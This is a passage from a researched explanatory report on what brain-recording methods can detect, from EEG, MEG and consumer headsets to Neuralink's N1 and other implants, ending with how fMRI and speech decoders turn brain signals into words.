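More electrodes help at first. Four can hardly distinguish activity on the left side of the brain from activity at the front, while 64 can separate activity in many broad areas. But the skull smooths the voltages between neighbouring electrodes, so beyond a few hundred, each new electrode mostly repeats its neighbours' readings, and the small differences that remain are easily lost in noise. Even perfect readings at every point on the scalp would not be enough to identify the currents inside the brain, because different arrangements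 of currents inside a conductor can produce identical voltages on its surface, as Hermann von Helmholtz showed in 1853.

Researchers get a single answer by adding assumptions, for instance that the weakest or smoothest pattern that fits the readings is the right one. They can also use an MRI scan of the person's head to calculate $L$ more accurately. Both can greatly improve the estimate, but if an assumption is wrong, the software will still produce a neat map that shows the activity in the wrong place.

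### Magnetic sensors

MEG measures the magnetic fields produced by the currents that EEG detects. The skull hardly distorts these fields, so MEG can usually locate activity more precisely than EEG, with the same fine timing. But different sources can still produce the same readings, and MEG is poor at detecting currents that point straight out towards the scalp.

The fields are also extremely weak, typically around 100 femtotesla, which is 500 million times weaker than the Earth's. Conventional MEG sensors are superconductors, so they only work when liquid helium keeps them a few degrees above absolute zero. The helium and its insulation require a rigid helmet that holds the sensors a few centimetres from the brain and fits smaller heads badly. The person has to keep still inside it, in a room that blocks outside magnetic fields.

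Optically pumped magnetometers detect the brain's magnetic field without liquid helium. A laser shines through a vapour of atoms such as rubidium, and a magnetic field changes how much of the light gets through. The sensors are small enough to sit against the scalp in a light helmet, so the wearer can turn her head. They also get a stronger signal because they are closer to the brain. They still need shielding from the Earth's magnetic field and from electrical equipment, so for now people can't use the helmet at home.

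MEG also picks up magnetic fields from sources other than the brain. *Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches* (Csaky, 2023) shows traces of eye blinks and heartbeats in MEG recordings, and a sharp peak at 60 cycles a second from the mains supply. Analysts can identify and remove much of this interference, because a heartbeat has a regular rhythm and blinks mostly affect the sensors at the front. Interference that coincides with the task is harder to remove. If Ruth blinks more when she sees the chicken, an analyst has to check whether the decoder is detecting her brain activity or her blinks.

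### Light and ultrasound

Near-infrared light can pass through skin and bone, and how strongly haemoglobin absorbs each wavelength depends on whether it carries oxygen. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) uses a cap that shines this light into the head and measures how much comes back out a few centimetres away. Tissue scatters the light heavily, so the reading covers a broad region and only the outer part of the cortex. One dense system in the survey by Yang and colleagues spaced its light sources and detectors 13 mm apart, and the researchers analysed one value a second. The light also crosses the scalp twice, where blood flow can change for reasons other than brain activity. To correct for this, researchers place some detectors very close to a light source, where most of the returning light has travelled only through the scalp.

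Functional ultrasound images blood in much finer detail than fMRI. A probe sends pulses of sound into the tissue, and software separates the echoes of moving blood cells from those of the surrounding tissue. Yang and colleagues give a scale of about 0.3 mm for one such study. A cube of that size would contain about 800 neurons, a thousandth as many as a 3 mm fMRI voxel.

The skull absorbs and distorts ultrasound, so the detailed human recordings have come from patients whose skulls were open for surgery or had a window of material that sound can pass through. Researchers have decoded finger movements through such windows, and one group recorded brain activity during natural behaviour over more than 20 months. Much less is possible through intact bone. Yang and colleagues describe a study that measured how the brain's blood vessels reacted when 13 people with intact skulls held their breath.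 Holding the breath causes a large change throughout the brain, so detecting it doesn't show that ultrasound could identify a thought.

The table compares the methods. The spatial figures are typical values rather than fixed limits, and the costs are order-of-magnitude estimates for research equipment.

| Method | Spatial detail | Timing | Coverage | Cost | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
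| fMRI | 2–3 mm, or about 0.4 mm at best | An image every second or two, with a lag of about 5 s | Whole brain | Millions of dollars | Fixed |
| EEG | Several centimetres | About 1 ms | Mostly outer cortex | Tens of thousands | Portable |
| MEG with helium | About a centimetre | About 1 ms | Mostly outer cortex | Millions | Fixed |
| MEG with optically pumped sensors | About a centimetre, sometimes better | About 1 ms | Cortex near the sensors | Hundreds of thousands to millions | Wearable in a shielded room |
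| fNIRS | 1–3 cm | Seconds | Outer cortex under the cap | Tens to hundreds of thousands | Wearable |
| Functional ultrasound | About 0.3 mm | Several images a second, with a lag of seconds | A slice or block under the opening | Around a hundred thousand | Small probe, but needs a skull opening |

Better engineering could change many of the entries in this table. Physics doesn't require an MEG system to cost millions, and cheaper shielding or better cancellation of outside fields could let optically pumped sensors work in ordinary rooms. Stronger magnets and better antennas have already made fMRI voxels smaller. The limits on ultrasound are partly physical, because software may be able to correct some of the skull's distortion but cannot restore sound that the bone has absorbed.

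Other limits would remain even with perfect sensors. Blood flow takes seconds to respond to neural activity, tissue scatters light, and different sources in the brain can produce the same electric or magnetic fields outside the head. Combining methods helps somewhat. For example, recording EEG inside an MRI scanner adds the timing of EEG to the spatial detail of MRI. But the two detect different effects of neural activity, so matching an event in the EEG to a particular voxel still requires assumptions.

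### Headbands, earbuds and headphones

Most consumer products based on these methods use EEG. *Recent Advances in Portable Dry Electrode EEG* lists several. NeuroSky's MindWave records from a single point on the forehead, mainly to monitor "attention" and "meditation" levels. InteraXon's Muse headbands have four recording electrodes, on the forehead and near the ears. The Muse S Athena, which went on sale in 2025, adds near-infrared sensors. The MW75 Neuro headphones, also available in 2025, have electrodes in the ear cushions and estimate how focused the wearer is.

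Nearly all consumer headsets use dry electrodes, which touch the skin without the gel that laboratories use. Makers put them on the forehead or around the ears because there is little hair there. But the eyes and the muscles of the face and jaw are close by, and they can produce larger voltages than the brain does. In a laboratory, a technician checks each electrode and asks the participant to sit still, but nobody does this at home, so there is no record of when the wearer was chewing or moving.

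Body movement, eye movement and sweat distort recordings of slower brain waves more than faster ones. *Validation of Neuphony 8-channel EEG flex cap* compared an eight-channel dry cap with a 64-channel laboratory system. The two gave similar results for the faster alpha and beta waves, at 8 to 30 cycles a second, but the dry cap showed somewhat more power in the slower delta and theta waves. The comparison took place in a controlled setting, so the difference would probably be larger in everyday use.

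Removing this noise can make a product seem less accurate. Yang and colleagues cite an analysis that compared many ways of processing data from the same EEG experiments, in which correcting for such interference sometimes lowered a decoder's accuracy. The decoder had probably been using the interference. If people frown when they concentrate, a headset could estimate concentration from the frown. That estimate might be good enough for the customer, but it wouldn't be based on brain activity, and a camera could probably provide it too.

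### Sleep stages

Sleep is the best-tested use of consumer EEG. Sleep laboratories use polysomnography, which records brain waves, eye movements, muscle activity and breathing through the night. An expert labels each 30-second period of the recording as waking, REM sleep or one of three stages of non-REM sleep: N1 (the lightest), N2 or N3 (the deepest). To validate a headband, researchers have people wear it during polysomnography and compare the headband's labels with the expert's.

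Accuracy alone is a poor measure of success here. N2 makes up about 41% of the night in these studies, so a device that always answered "N2" would be right 41% of the time. Researchers therefore also report Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} ,$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement one would expect by chance. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

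Markov, Elgendi and Menon (2025), in *Evaluating the performance of wearable EEG sleep monitoring devices*, combined 43 validation studies, 24 of which tested prototypes rather than products on sale. In those that used all five labels, average accuracy was 78% and average kappa was 0.68. They also report that human experts agree with one another about 82.6% of the time. If one assumes that the experts' labels follow the average proportions of each stage in these studies, chance agreement is about 26%, and the experts' kappa comes out at

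$$\frac{0.826 - 0.263}{1 - 0.263} \approx 0.76 .$$

So the average device comes fairly close to a second human expert.

The devices detected deep sleep (average kappa 0.76) much better than N1, the transition from waking to sleep (0.31). Deep sleep produces large, slow waves over much of the brain, so a few electrodes on the forehead can detect it. N1 has no equally obvious sign, and human experts also agree least about it. Headbands are thus good at detecting a state that involves much of the brain and lasts for many minutes, unlike a passing thought.

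Results for the same product can vary widely between studies. The examples below all come from Markov and colleagues, except the Muse-S result.

| Device | People | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Muse-S headband | 47 adults | 0.76 |
| Dreem headband | 25 mostly healthy adults | 0.73 |
| Dreem headband | 62 older adults, 12 of them with Alzheimer's disease | 0.58 |
| Somfit forehead patch | 106 people with known or suspected sleep apnoea | 0.67 |
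| Somfit forehead patch | 27 healthy young adults | 0.47 |
| In-ear prototype | 10 healthy young adults, at home | 0.72 |

According to *Morning Appointment Time Rather Than Training Load Affects Sleep*, Dreem's manufacturer ran the study of 25 people. The people in the less favourable study were on average 35 years older and some had dementia, which could explain the gap without the company having inflated its result. A 70-year-old customer would still probably get a result closer to the lower figure.

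Lanthier, Foti and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the performance of a portable electroencephalographic sleep monitor*, tested the Muse-S on 56 adults for one night in a laboratory. They describe their assessment as independent, although InteraXon's own software labelled the headband data. The company could not see the laboratory recordings, except for the times when the lights went off and on. Kappa was 0.76, about the same as for two human experts, but it covers only 47 recordings because the researchers had to discard nine with poor signal. The headband also overestimated deep sleep, finding 75 minutes on average compared with 60 in the laboratory recordings.

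Technicians fitted the headbands in that study, as is typical. Only 11 of the 43 studies that Markov and colleagues collected took place at home, and participants put the device on themselves in only one of them, the study of the in-ear prototype. Most of the studies lasted a single night. Lanthier and colleagues noticed that the Muse-S signal seemed to deteriorate with wear after 14 to 20 nights. Products can also be discontinued. *Nightly variations in sleep quality and next-day cognitive performance* reports falling short of its planned 30 participants because support for its Dreem headbands ended during the study.

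### Drowsiness, attention and simple commands

Like sleep, drowsiness affects large parts of the brain for a while, so a few electrodes should be able to detect it. *Smart Wearable EEG Devices*, a 2026 review, reports that one system with electrodes in the ear was about 93% accurate. Only nine people took part, and the review describes the wider evidence on drowsiness, fatigue and attention as mixed and based on small groups. Drowsy driving is also rare compared with alert driving, so even an accurate detector could give mostly false alarms. If a driver is drowsy 2% of the time and the device is right 93% of the time in either state, 1,000 checks would produce about 19 correct alarms and 69 false ones.

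Headset makers make their biggest claims about attention and meditation. InteraXon markets its Muse headset as "your personal meditation coach" and advertises better focus, sleep and mental performance. While the wearer meditates, an app turns her brain waves into sounds. *Neurofeedback and meditation technology in outpatient offender treatment* explains that storms and heavy rain stand for wandering thoughts, and birdsong for calm focus. Wearers are meant to learn to calm their minds by trying to produce birdsong.

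There is some evidence that Muse's weather feedback tracks attention. *Neurophysiological mechanisms of focused attention meditation*, a review, describes a study in which periods that Muse classified as mind-wandering were linked to mistakes in counting breaths. Muse's measures also explained about 30% of the variation in how mindful people said they were in general. That is a respectable result for four electrodes, but it comes from a comparison with questionnaires, not with what people were thinking at the time.

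The evidence that the feedback works is weaker. *Consumer-Grade Neurofeedback With Mindfulness Meditation* (Treves, Bajwa and colleagues, 2025) combined 16 randomised trials, most of which used Muse, with 763 participants in total. People with headsets reported slightly less distress, by about a sixth of a standard deviation, than control groups, many of which used an ordinary meditation app. Treves and colleagues found no evidence that headset users became more mindful, performed better on cognitive tests or learned to change the brain waves in question, and they suggest that the small benefit may be a placebo effect. These trials count against the claim that Muse improves focus, but they don't show that it measures attention badly, since an accurate measurement could still fail to teach anyone anything.

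InteraXon keeps its algorithm secret, so outsiders can't easily check what "calm" means. Treves and colleagues think it probably rewards alpha and theta waves. If so, part of the score depends on slow waves that movement easily contaminates, and someone might get more birdsong just by sitting still. The company's software is designed to remove signals from the muscles and eyes.

EEG can also let people give simple commands. When someone looks at a flickering light, her visual cortex responds at the same frequency, so a computer can tell which of several lights she is looking at if each flickers at a different rate. She can also give a command by imagining that she is moving part of her body, which changes the rhythms over the motor areas of her brain. In *Systematic Benchmarking of a Dry Electrode EEG Prototype*, 19 people performed both tasks while wearing dry and gel electrodes at the same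 time. Accuracy was 80% with dry electrodes and 81% with gel on the flicker task, and 72% and 71% on imagined movement. The researchers were testing their own prototype in a controlled setting, but the result suggests that dry electrodes needn't be much worse than gel when people cooperate and sit still.

Even so, these commands carry little information. A system with two equally likely options that is right 72% of the time conveys about 0.15 bits per command, so a user needs about seven attempts to convey as much as one reliable yes or no. The user also has to choose to look at the light or imagine the movement. If Ruth ordered soup this way, the headset would detect her order, as a keyboard would, but not why she wanted it.

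Legislators have nonetheless described neural data in much broader terms. Colorado and California added neural data to the sensitive information in their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut passed similar measures in 2025. Colorado's legislators declared that neural data can reveal information about health, mental states, emotions and cognitive functioning. UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025, which treats such data as sensitive because others could use it to infer people's mental states. The validation studies of consumer headsets support part of this description, since sleep and drowsiness are mental states in a broad sense and poor sleep can be a sign of illness. The evidence on attention is thin, and none of these studies shows a headset revealing what someone is thinking about or values. It is still reasonable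 to protect the data now, because a company that keeps the raw recordings could analyse them again with better software. However, the definitions can be a little arbitrary. California's covers measurements of the nervous system but excludes anything inferred from other kinds of data, so a headband's record of when someone fell asleep counts as neural data, while an estimate of her mood from her typing does not.

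## What implanted electrodes detect

An electrode inside the skull avoids most of the blurring that limits a headband because it sits on the brain's surface or among the neurons. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes invasive electrodes as the only way to record single neurons in a living human brain, and notes that the data are highly localised. Surgeons must open the skull to implant most of these electrodes, so nearly all the evidence comes from people with severe paralysis and from patients who needed brain surgery anyway.

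### From voltage to spikes

When a neuron fires, charged atoms rush across its membrane and briefly change the voltage in the fluid outside. This change fades quickly with distance. *From End to End*, a review of these recordings, puts the range of a single wire electrode at about 140 micrometres, or roughly two hair's breadths. At 30,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, a sphere of that radius contains

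$$\tfrac{4}{3}\pi\,(0.14\ \text{mm})^3 \times 30{,}000\ \frac{\text{neurons}}{\text{mm}^3} \approx 345\ \text{neurons}.$$

Many neurons near an implanted electrode rarely fire, and the spikes of most others are too faint to tell apart. Researchers can sometimes isolate several neurons on one electrode but often can't isolate any, so one per electrode is a reasonable average.

The electrode picks up a continuous voltage, and software has to find the spikes in it. *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human* (2025) gives typical settings. The participant had two implanted arrays of 96 electrodes each. The equipment kept frequencies between 0.3 and 7,500 cycles a second and measured the voltage 30,000 times a second, which gives about 30 measurements per spike. Software usually filters out the slower waves and then counts every dip that goes well beyond the noise. If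 the noise is around 10 microvolts, for example, it might count any dip below −45 microvolts.

Neurons at different distances and angles produce spikes of different shapes, so software can also try to work out which spikes came from the same cell, which is called spike sorting. Many BCIs skip this step and count all the spikes on each electrode, which is often good enough for controlling a cursor.

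The equipment in the vehicle study recorded 16 bits per measurement, which came to 480,000 bits per second for each electrode. At the same settings, an implant with 1,024 electrodes would produce about 490 million bits per second. *Bidirectional Wireless Communication for Weakly Coupled Implantable Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) lists a compressed data rate of a few hundred thousand bits per second for Neuralink's N1, which has 1,024 electrodes. An implant of this kind therefore has to discard almost all of the voltage trace before transmitting. Most of the discarded data is noise, but nobody can search it later for information that the designers chose not to keep.

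### Surface grids and penetrating arrays

Electrocorticography (ECoG) uses a grid of electrodes on the surface of the brain. Like a scalp electrode, each contact mostly picks up the combined activity of many thousands of neurons, but from a much smaller area and without the skull in between. Penetrating electrodes go a few millimetres into the cortex, where they can detect spikes. The Utah array, the usual research device, is a chip about four millimetres square with roughly a hundred stiff needles.

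Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026) conclude in *From Neurons to Conversation* that no type of electrode is best at everything. A surface grid damages less tissue and can cover the areas for the lips, tongue and hand at once, but a penetrating array gives much finer detail about one small patch.

### Calibration and drift

To turn spikes into commands, the software has to learn how the user's neurons respond when she wants to move. A paralysed person can't show where she is trying to move her hand, so the researchers put a target on a screen and ask her to try to reach it. They then assume that she intended to move towards the target. That gives them pairs of spike counts and intended movements, from which they can fit a decoder. A simple one estimates the cursor's horizontal speed as

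$$\hat{v} = \sum_i w_i\,(r_i - b_i) ,$$

where $r_i$ is the number of spikes on electrode $i$ in the last fraction of a second, $b_i$ is the usual number when the user is at rest, and $w_i$ is a weight. A second set of weights gives the vertical speed. Once the cursor starts moving, she can see its errors and correct them, as someone does with an unfamiliar mouse.

The signals drift because an electrode may shift by a few micrometres and stop detecting one neuron or start detecting another, and because firing rates vary with the state of the body. Suppose an electrode usually records 10 spikes at rest and has a weight of 0.5 centimetres per second. If its resting count rises to 14, the cursor will slide sideways at 2 centimetres per second while the user is doing nothing. To recalibrate, the user repeats the exercise with the targets to get new values for $w_i$ and $b_i$.

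*50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026), an article on the Polish technology site Chip.pl, reports that Neuralink's participants spent about 55 minutes a week on calibration, mostly in daily ten-minute sessions. In October 2026 the company announced that it had trained models on more than 50,000 hours of participants' recordings. Most of these recordings were not labelled with what the person was trying to do. The models identify patterns that recur in the activity and convert the drifting spike counts into a more stable set of numbers for the decoder.

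For some participants, calibration fell to about ten minutes a week. Some decoders worked for more than three weeks, and in one experiment a decoder still worked about 20 months after its calibration. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports that Neuralink moved a model from one participant to another, changed only 1% of its weights, and found that it outperformed the second person's existing decoder. This transfer involved only one pair of people, and all of these results come from Neuralink. Research outside the company also supports the general approach. *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* describes a model trained on 2,000 hours of recordings from more than 30 monkeys and humans, which improved decoding on eight other tasks.

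The 50,000 hours of recordings, about 5.7 years, come from a few millimetres of movement cortex in a few dozen people at most, and the first participant alone supplied more than 9,000 of those hours. More hours from the same place would help with drift but reveal little about the rest of the brain.

### Neuralink's N1

Neuralink's N1 implant is about the size of a coin and sits in a hole in the skull. According to Popular Science's *Neuralink admits patient’s brain implant is partially ‘retracted’*, a surgical robot inserts the implant's 64 threads, each thinner than a hair and carrying 16 electrodes, into the motor cortex, which sends commands to the muscles. Neuralink calls the product Telepathy, but The Debrief's *Neuralink's First Human Trials Mark One Year of Control Through Telepathy* points out that the name is mostly marketing, since the device doesn't let anyone read or transfer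 thoughts.

The first participant, Noland Arbaugh, received his implant in January 2024 and was soon moving a cursor. About a month later, the implant stopped working well because most of the threads had come loose. Investor.bg's *Neuralink получи зелена светлина да имплантира чипа си във втори пациент*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, cites Arbaugh as saying Neuralink told him that only about 15% of the threads had stayed in place and that his brain had moved up to three times as much as the company expected. That would leave about 150 working electrodes. He still regained much of his control after Neuralink changed the software.

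For the second participant, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let Neuralink insert threads eight millimetres deep, instead of three to five. Elon Musk then estimated that about 400 of the 1,024 electrodes were giving signals, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Neuralink has since reported better signals in 18 of the 20 participants after Arbaugh. This doesn't show how many electrodes work in a typical participant, or for how long.

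Neuralink had 21 participants in late January 2026, according to company announcements collected by Tesla Mag, a French site. UCLH (2026), a London hospital trust, confirms that it operated on seven of them in the British trial. By November 2026 Neuralink was claiming more than 30 participants. Neurotech Reports' *BCI Competitors Race to Rack Up Human Participants* (2025) had placed Neuralink far behind older firms in the field, despite its lead in funding and publicity.

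These implants are experimental medical devices. No regulator has approved the N1, and people can get one only by joining a trial. In November 2026 the FDA allowed Neuralink to start LINK, a trial for people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Neuralink calls it the first pivotal trial of an implantable BCI in the United States, meaning one that could support an application to sell the device. Silverman cautions in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that permission to run the trial is not approval of the implant, and that the company did not announce the trial's size or length.

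### How fast users can control a cursor

Neuralink reports that able-bodied people average 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse, and that several participants have reached this range. Some have also typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements that stand for letters. The October 2026 announcement included a new record of 11.32 bits per second.

Researchers often measure cursor control with a game in which the user clicks on whichever square of a grid lights up. If the grid has $N$ squares, and the user makes $C$ correct clicks and $I$ wrong ones in $t$ seconds, a common formula for the information rate is

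$$B = \frac{\log_2(N-1)\,(C-I)}{t} .$$

For example, 70 correct clicks and one wrong one in a minute give about 11.3 bits per second on a grid of 900 squares, but only 5.9 on a grid of 36. According to Chip.pl, laboratories use different tasks and formulas, so one can't simply rank their results.

These rates are close to the 10 bits per second that Zheng and Meister predicted for communication between a brain and a computer. They support the theory only weakly, because the game measures pointing, and nobody can point at the next square before noticing it. Musk wrote in October 2026 that within a few years Telepathy would be faster than the fastest human speech or typing. Tesla Mag notes that Neuralink has published neither a date nor a figure for this.

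### The VOICE trial

In a separate trial called VOICE, Neuralink is trying to restore speech to people who have lost it. The implant still records from areas that control movement, here of the mouth, tongue and throat, and software turns the signals into text or a synthetic voice. The company is aiming for 140 words a minute, about the speed of conversation. One participant reached 75 words a minute with 5.8% errors in the first week, according to *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026). This early result from one person may not be typical.

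In autumn 2026, engineers spent 72 hours testing new features in the home of a participant with ALS. He could phone his wife in a synthetic voice, dictate text into iPhone apps and give tasks to Grok, an AI agent that then operated his computer. The system also detected when he was trying to speak, which until then had required pressing a button. Chip.pl reports that Neuralink tested these prototypes with one participant and has not published detailed data on their speed, accuracy or reliability.

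Outsiders have little evidence for judging the company's results overall. Neuralink submitted a paper on its first three patients to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to The Debrief's *Neuralink Submits First Human Clinical Data for Peer Review*. But most of the figures above come from the company's own posts, which tend to give individual users' stories and records set by the best participant on a good day. Results for everyone who received the implant, including those for whom it worked badly, would be a better basis for judging it.

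### Other implants

Synchron's Stentrode avoids open brain surgery. Doctors push a mesh tube with electrodes through a blood vessel until it lies near the motor cortex. Khajehnejad and colleagues describe the tradeoff as a weaker signal that is harder to trace to one place.

Precision Neuroscience makes Layer 7, a thin film with 1,024 electrodes that lies on the brain's surface. Surgeons can use several films together, for up to 4,096 electrodes. Precision Neuroscience (2025) announced a journal paper on its first five human patients, who received the film during operations they were having anyway. The FDA cleared the film in 2025 for use of up to 30 days, so the clearance doesn't cover a permanent BCI.

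Paradromics claims that its Connexus implant achieves more than 200 bits per second, which it describes as 10 to 20 times the rate in Neuralink's trials. The figures come from tests in which researchers played sounds to sheep and measured how well they could identify the sounds from the recorded brain activity (Paradromics, 2026). This is a sensible test of how much information the hardware can pick up, but the sheep weren't trying to communicate anything, so the comparison with Neuralink's trials, in which people moved a cursor, is misleading.

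Chinese groups have also moved quickly. *Clinical Translation of Brain-Computer Interface in China* (2026) cites a study in which an implant placed outside the dura, the brain's tough outer membrane, helped restore hand function after a complete spinal cord injury. Chip.pl reports that a Chinese brain implant has entered the country's health-insurance system. If so, at least one of these devices is moving from research into ordinary medical care, though still as a treatment for disability.

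### One neuron in 16 million

If each of the N1's electrodes records one neuron, its coverage of the cortex is

$$\frac{1{,}024}{16{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{16\ \text{million}} .$$

With 400 working electrodes, an implant would record one neuron in 40 million. Neuralink plans to increase the number of electrodes to about 3,000, which would raise the share to one in 5 million.

In *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis*, Stevenson and Kording (2011) found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years over five decades. Going from 1,024 neurons to 16 billion takes about 24 doublings, since $\log_2(15.6\ \text{million}) \approx 23.9$, which would take about 177 years at their more exact figure of 7.4 years per doubling.

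Growth in the number of neurons recorded at once seems to have sped up somewhat. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (2021) found that electrode recordings had kept to the original trend and that optical imaging had grown faster. Stevenson later revised his estimate of the doubling time to six years, according to xcorr's *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021). In their 2024 roadmap, Mineault and colleagues estimated doubling times of 5.2 years for electrodes and 1.6 years for imaging, using recordings since 1990.

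| Estimate | Doubling time | Years from 1,024 neurons to 16 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Electrodes, Stevenson and Kording | 7.4 years | 177 |
| Electrodes, Stevenson's later figure | 6 years | 143 |
| Electrodes, Mineault and colleagues | 5.2 years | 124 |
| Optical imaging, Mineault and colleagues | 1.6 years | 38 |

The last row is not a forecast for people. In calcium imaging, the main optical method, neurons produce a protein that glows when they are active, and a microscope films them. Researchers usually have to alter an animal's genes or inject a virus to make the neurons produce this protein. The microscope also needs an opening or window in the skull and can't image much deeper than a millimetre. The largest calcium imaging recordings are from mice, and the largest electrode recordings are also mostly from animals. Of the ten largest electrode recordings that Mineault and colleagues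 found, nine used Neuropixels probes, which are needles with many recording sites that laboratories use mainly in rodents.

Human implants went from the 96-electrode array that a paralysed man received in 2004 to Arbaugh's 1,024 electrodes in 2024, roughly one doubling every six years. But two devices are too few to establish a trend, and the number of electrodes is not the number of neurons recorded. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) also warns that "recording from N neurons" has come to mean different things as methods have multiplied. All of these dates are therefore very uncertain. A new method could make them far too late, and damage to the brain could stop the trend long before then.

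### Damage from more electrodes

Every electrode inserted into the brain damages some of the tissue it is meant to record. It tears small blood vessels and nerve fibres on the way in. Immune cells then gather around it, and over weeks or months a scar can form that separates the electrode from nearby neurons. The brain also moves slightly with every heartbeat and breath, so a stiff electrode keeps rubbing against the softer tissue.

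An implant can remain useful despite the damage. In the vehicle study, the participant could still control a car after the electrodes had been in place for more than five years, even though their signal-to-noise ratio had fallen to about a third of its first-year level.

Flexible threads move with the brain and should cause less damage, but they are too soft to push in by themselves. *Repeatable, low-drift recordings in behaving nonhuman primates using flexible microelectrodes* describes one solution in monkeys. The researchers pushed a steel guide tube through the dura and used a tungsten wire to carry the electrode to the right depth. They added a second tube to support the electrode because, in earlier attempts by other groups, the wire had sometimes got stuck or pulled the electrode back out.

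Even very thin threads would take up a lot of room if there were enough of them. At one neuron per electrode and 16 electrodes per thread, recording the whole cortex would take a billion threads. Suppose each is 20 micrometres wide and 5 thick, and runs through 3 millimetres of cortex. Together they would occupy

$$10^9 \times 0.02 \times 0.005 \times 3\ \text{mm}^3 = 300{,}000\ \text{mm}^3 ,$$

or 300 cubic centimetres, more than half the volume of the cortex's grey matter. A robot that inserted one thread per second would need 32 years. If each electrode could separate ten neurons, the threads would take up only 30 cubic centimetres, but that is still a great deal of foreign material to put in someone's head. The electronics would also give off heat, which can itself harm brain tissue. An implant with ten or a hundred times as many electrodes as the N1 is quite plausible, but recording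 every neuron would probably require something other than more threads.

### Why so few neurons can move a cursor

Someone who loses 85% of his threads can still move a cursor because many neurons in the motor cortex carry overlapping information about the same movement. In a standard simplified model, neuron $i$ fires at a rate of

$$r_i = b_i + m_i \cos(\theta - \theta_i) ,$$

where $\theta$ is the direction of the intended movement and $\theta_i$ is the direction for which the neuron fires most. A neuron that prefers rightward movements might fire 30 times a second for right, 20 for up or down, and 10 for left. It can't distinguish up from down, but a neuron that prefers upward movements can. If the neurons' noise is independent, averaging over 100 of them reduces the error to a tenth. In practice some of the noise is common to all of them, so the gain is smaller.

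Recording from a small fraction of neurons works much like an opinion poll. A random sample of a thousand voters gives about the same accuracy in a small country as in a large one, so the fraction of voters sampled hardly matters. It also hardly matters that the N1 records only one neuron in 16 million, as long as researchers want to know something that the sampled neurons all help to signal. But the N1's sample isn't random, because all of its neurons lie in one small region. Its recordings could therefore be very informative about that region's activity and still be useless for predicting activity elsewhere in the brain.

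We have no good reason to expect a belief or a value to be as easy to read from one small patch of brain as an intended movement. Even within language, Khajehnejad and colleagues report that the brain represents sounds and mouth movements in fairly localised areas, and word meanings much more broadly. Calibration would also be harder, because Ruth can try to move her hand left when a researcher asks, but she can't change how much she cares about animals on request.

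Implants can get useful signals from outside the motor cortex. One of the two arrays in the vehicle study was in the posterior parietal cortex, which helps plan movements. The researchers used it to find out where a man wanted a car to go, but he already knew this and was trying to communicate it.

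## How decoders turn brain signals into words and pictures

A decoder for a cursor or a car only has to estimate a direction and a speed. A decoder that produces sentences has to choose among far more possible outputs, and a brain recording rarely contains enough information for that. Researchers therefore combine the recording with a model of what people usually say, or of what photographs usually look like. The output is then much easier to read, but it is harder to tell how much of it came from the brain.

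### Working out what someone heard from an fMRI scan

In 2023, Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin published a decoder that turned fMRI recordings into continuous text. According to Physics World, volunteers listened to 16 hours of narrated stories in the scanner, and the researchers fitted a separate model to each person. Science News' *Neuroscientists decoded people's thoughts using brain scans* reports that three people took part.

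The decoder works by guessing and checking. A language model first converts the words of the stories into lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each phrase. The researchers use these numbers to fit an encoding model, which predicts how each voxel will respond to a given phrase. When the participant hears a new story, the language model generates several possible openings. The encoding model predicts the brain activity each would cause, and the software keeps the openings whose predictions best match the scan. The language model then generates continuations of those, and this cycle, called a beam search, repeats until the story ends.

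Suppose the text so far is "she opened the", and the language model proposes "letter", "envelope" and "window". "Letter" and "envelope" have similar meanings, so the encoding model predicts similar brain activity for both. The scan might rule out "window" but match the other two predictions almost equally well. This is why the decoder tends to recover the gist of a story but miss the exact words.

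Guessing and checking also helps with the slow response of blood flow, which makes the responses to about 27 words overlap in each voxel. Separating them directly would be very hard. Instead, the encoding model can add up its predicted responses to all the words in a candidate sentence, and the software can compare the total with the scan.

UT Austin's *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People's Minds* describes the output as the gist of what someone heard or thought, not a word-for-word transcript. The text was close to the original about half the time, though that figure depends on what one counts as close. NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* reports that when participants imagined telling one of five short stories, the researchers could work out which one from the decoder's output. A random guess would be right one time in five, and picking the right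 story requires only about 2.3 bits of information, so it is much easier than transcribing the story. When participants watched short silent films, the decoder produced general descriptions of the events, so it must have picked up something about meaning and not just the sound of words.

A sceptic quoted in MIT Technology Review's *Brain scans can translate a person's thoughts into words* (2023) fairly described the method when he or she said that the AI "makes up sentences from vague information", but that information did come from the brain. When Tang and colleagues used a model fitted to one person to decode another person's scans, the results were barely above chance. The language model was just as fluent in that test, so fluency alone could not have produced the better results they got when the model was fitted to the person being scanned.

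### From attempted speech to text

Speech implants start from a much stronger signal. The participant, who can no longer speak intelligibly, tries to say a sentence while electrodes record from the part of the motor cortex that controls the lips, tongue and throat. A neural network converts the spikes into continually updated probabilities for each of the roughly 39 phonemes, the basic sounds of English. A search through a dictionary then finds words that fit the phonemes, and a language model helps choose between words that fit about equally well. For example, if the network gives "oo" and "oh" similar probabilities, the word could be "soup" or "soap", but the language model will favor "soup" after "a bowl of".

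Using phonemes greatly reduces the training data needed. A participant can't practise 125,000 words, but a few hundred sentences contain all the phonemes many times over. The decoder can then use the dictionary to combine phonemes into words the participant never practised.

Researchers usually score the result by its word error rate,

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N} ,$$

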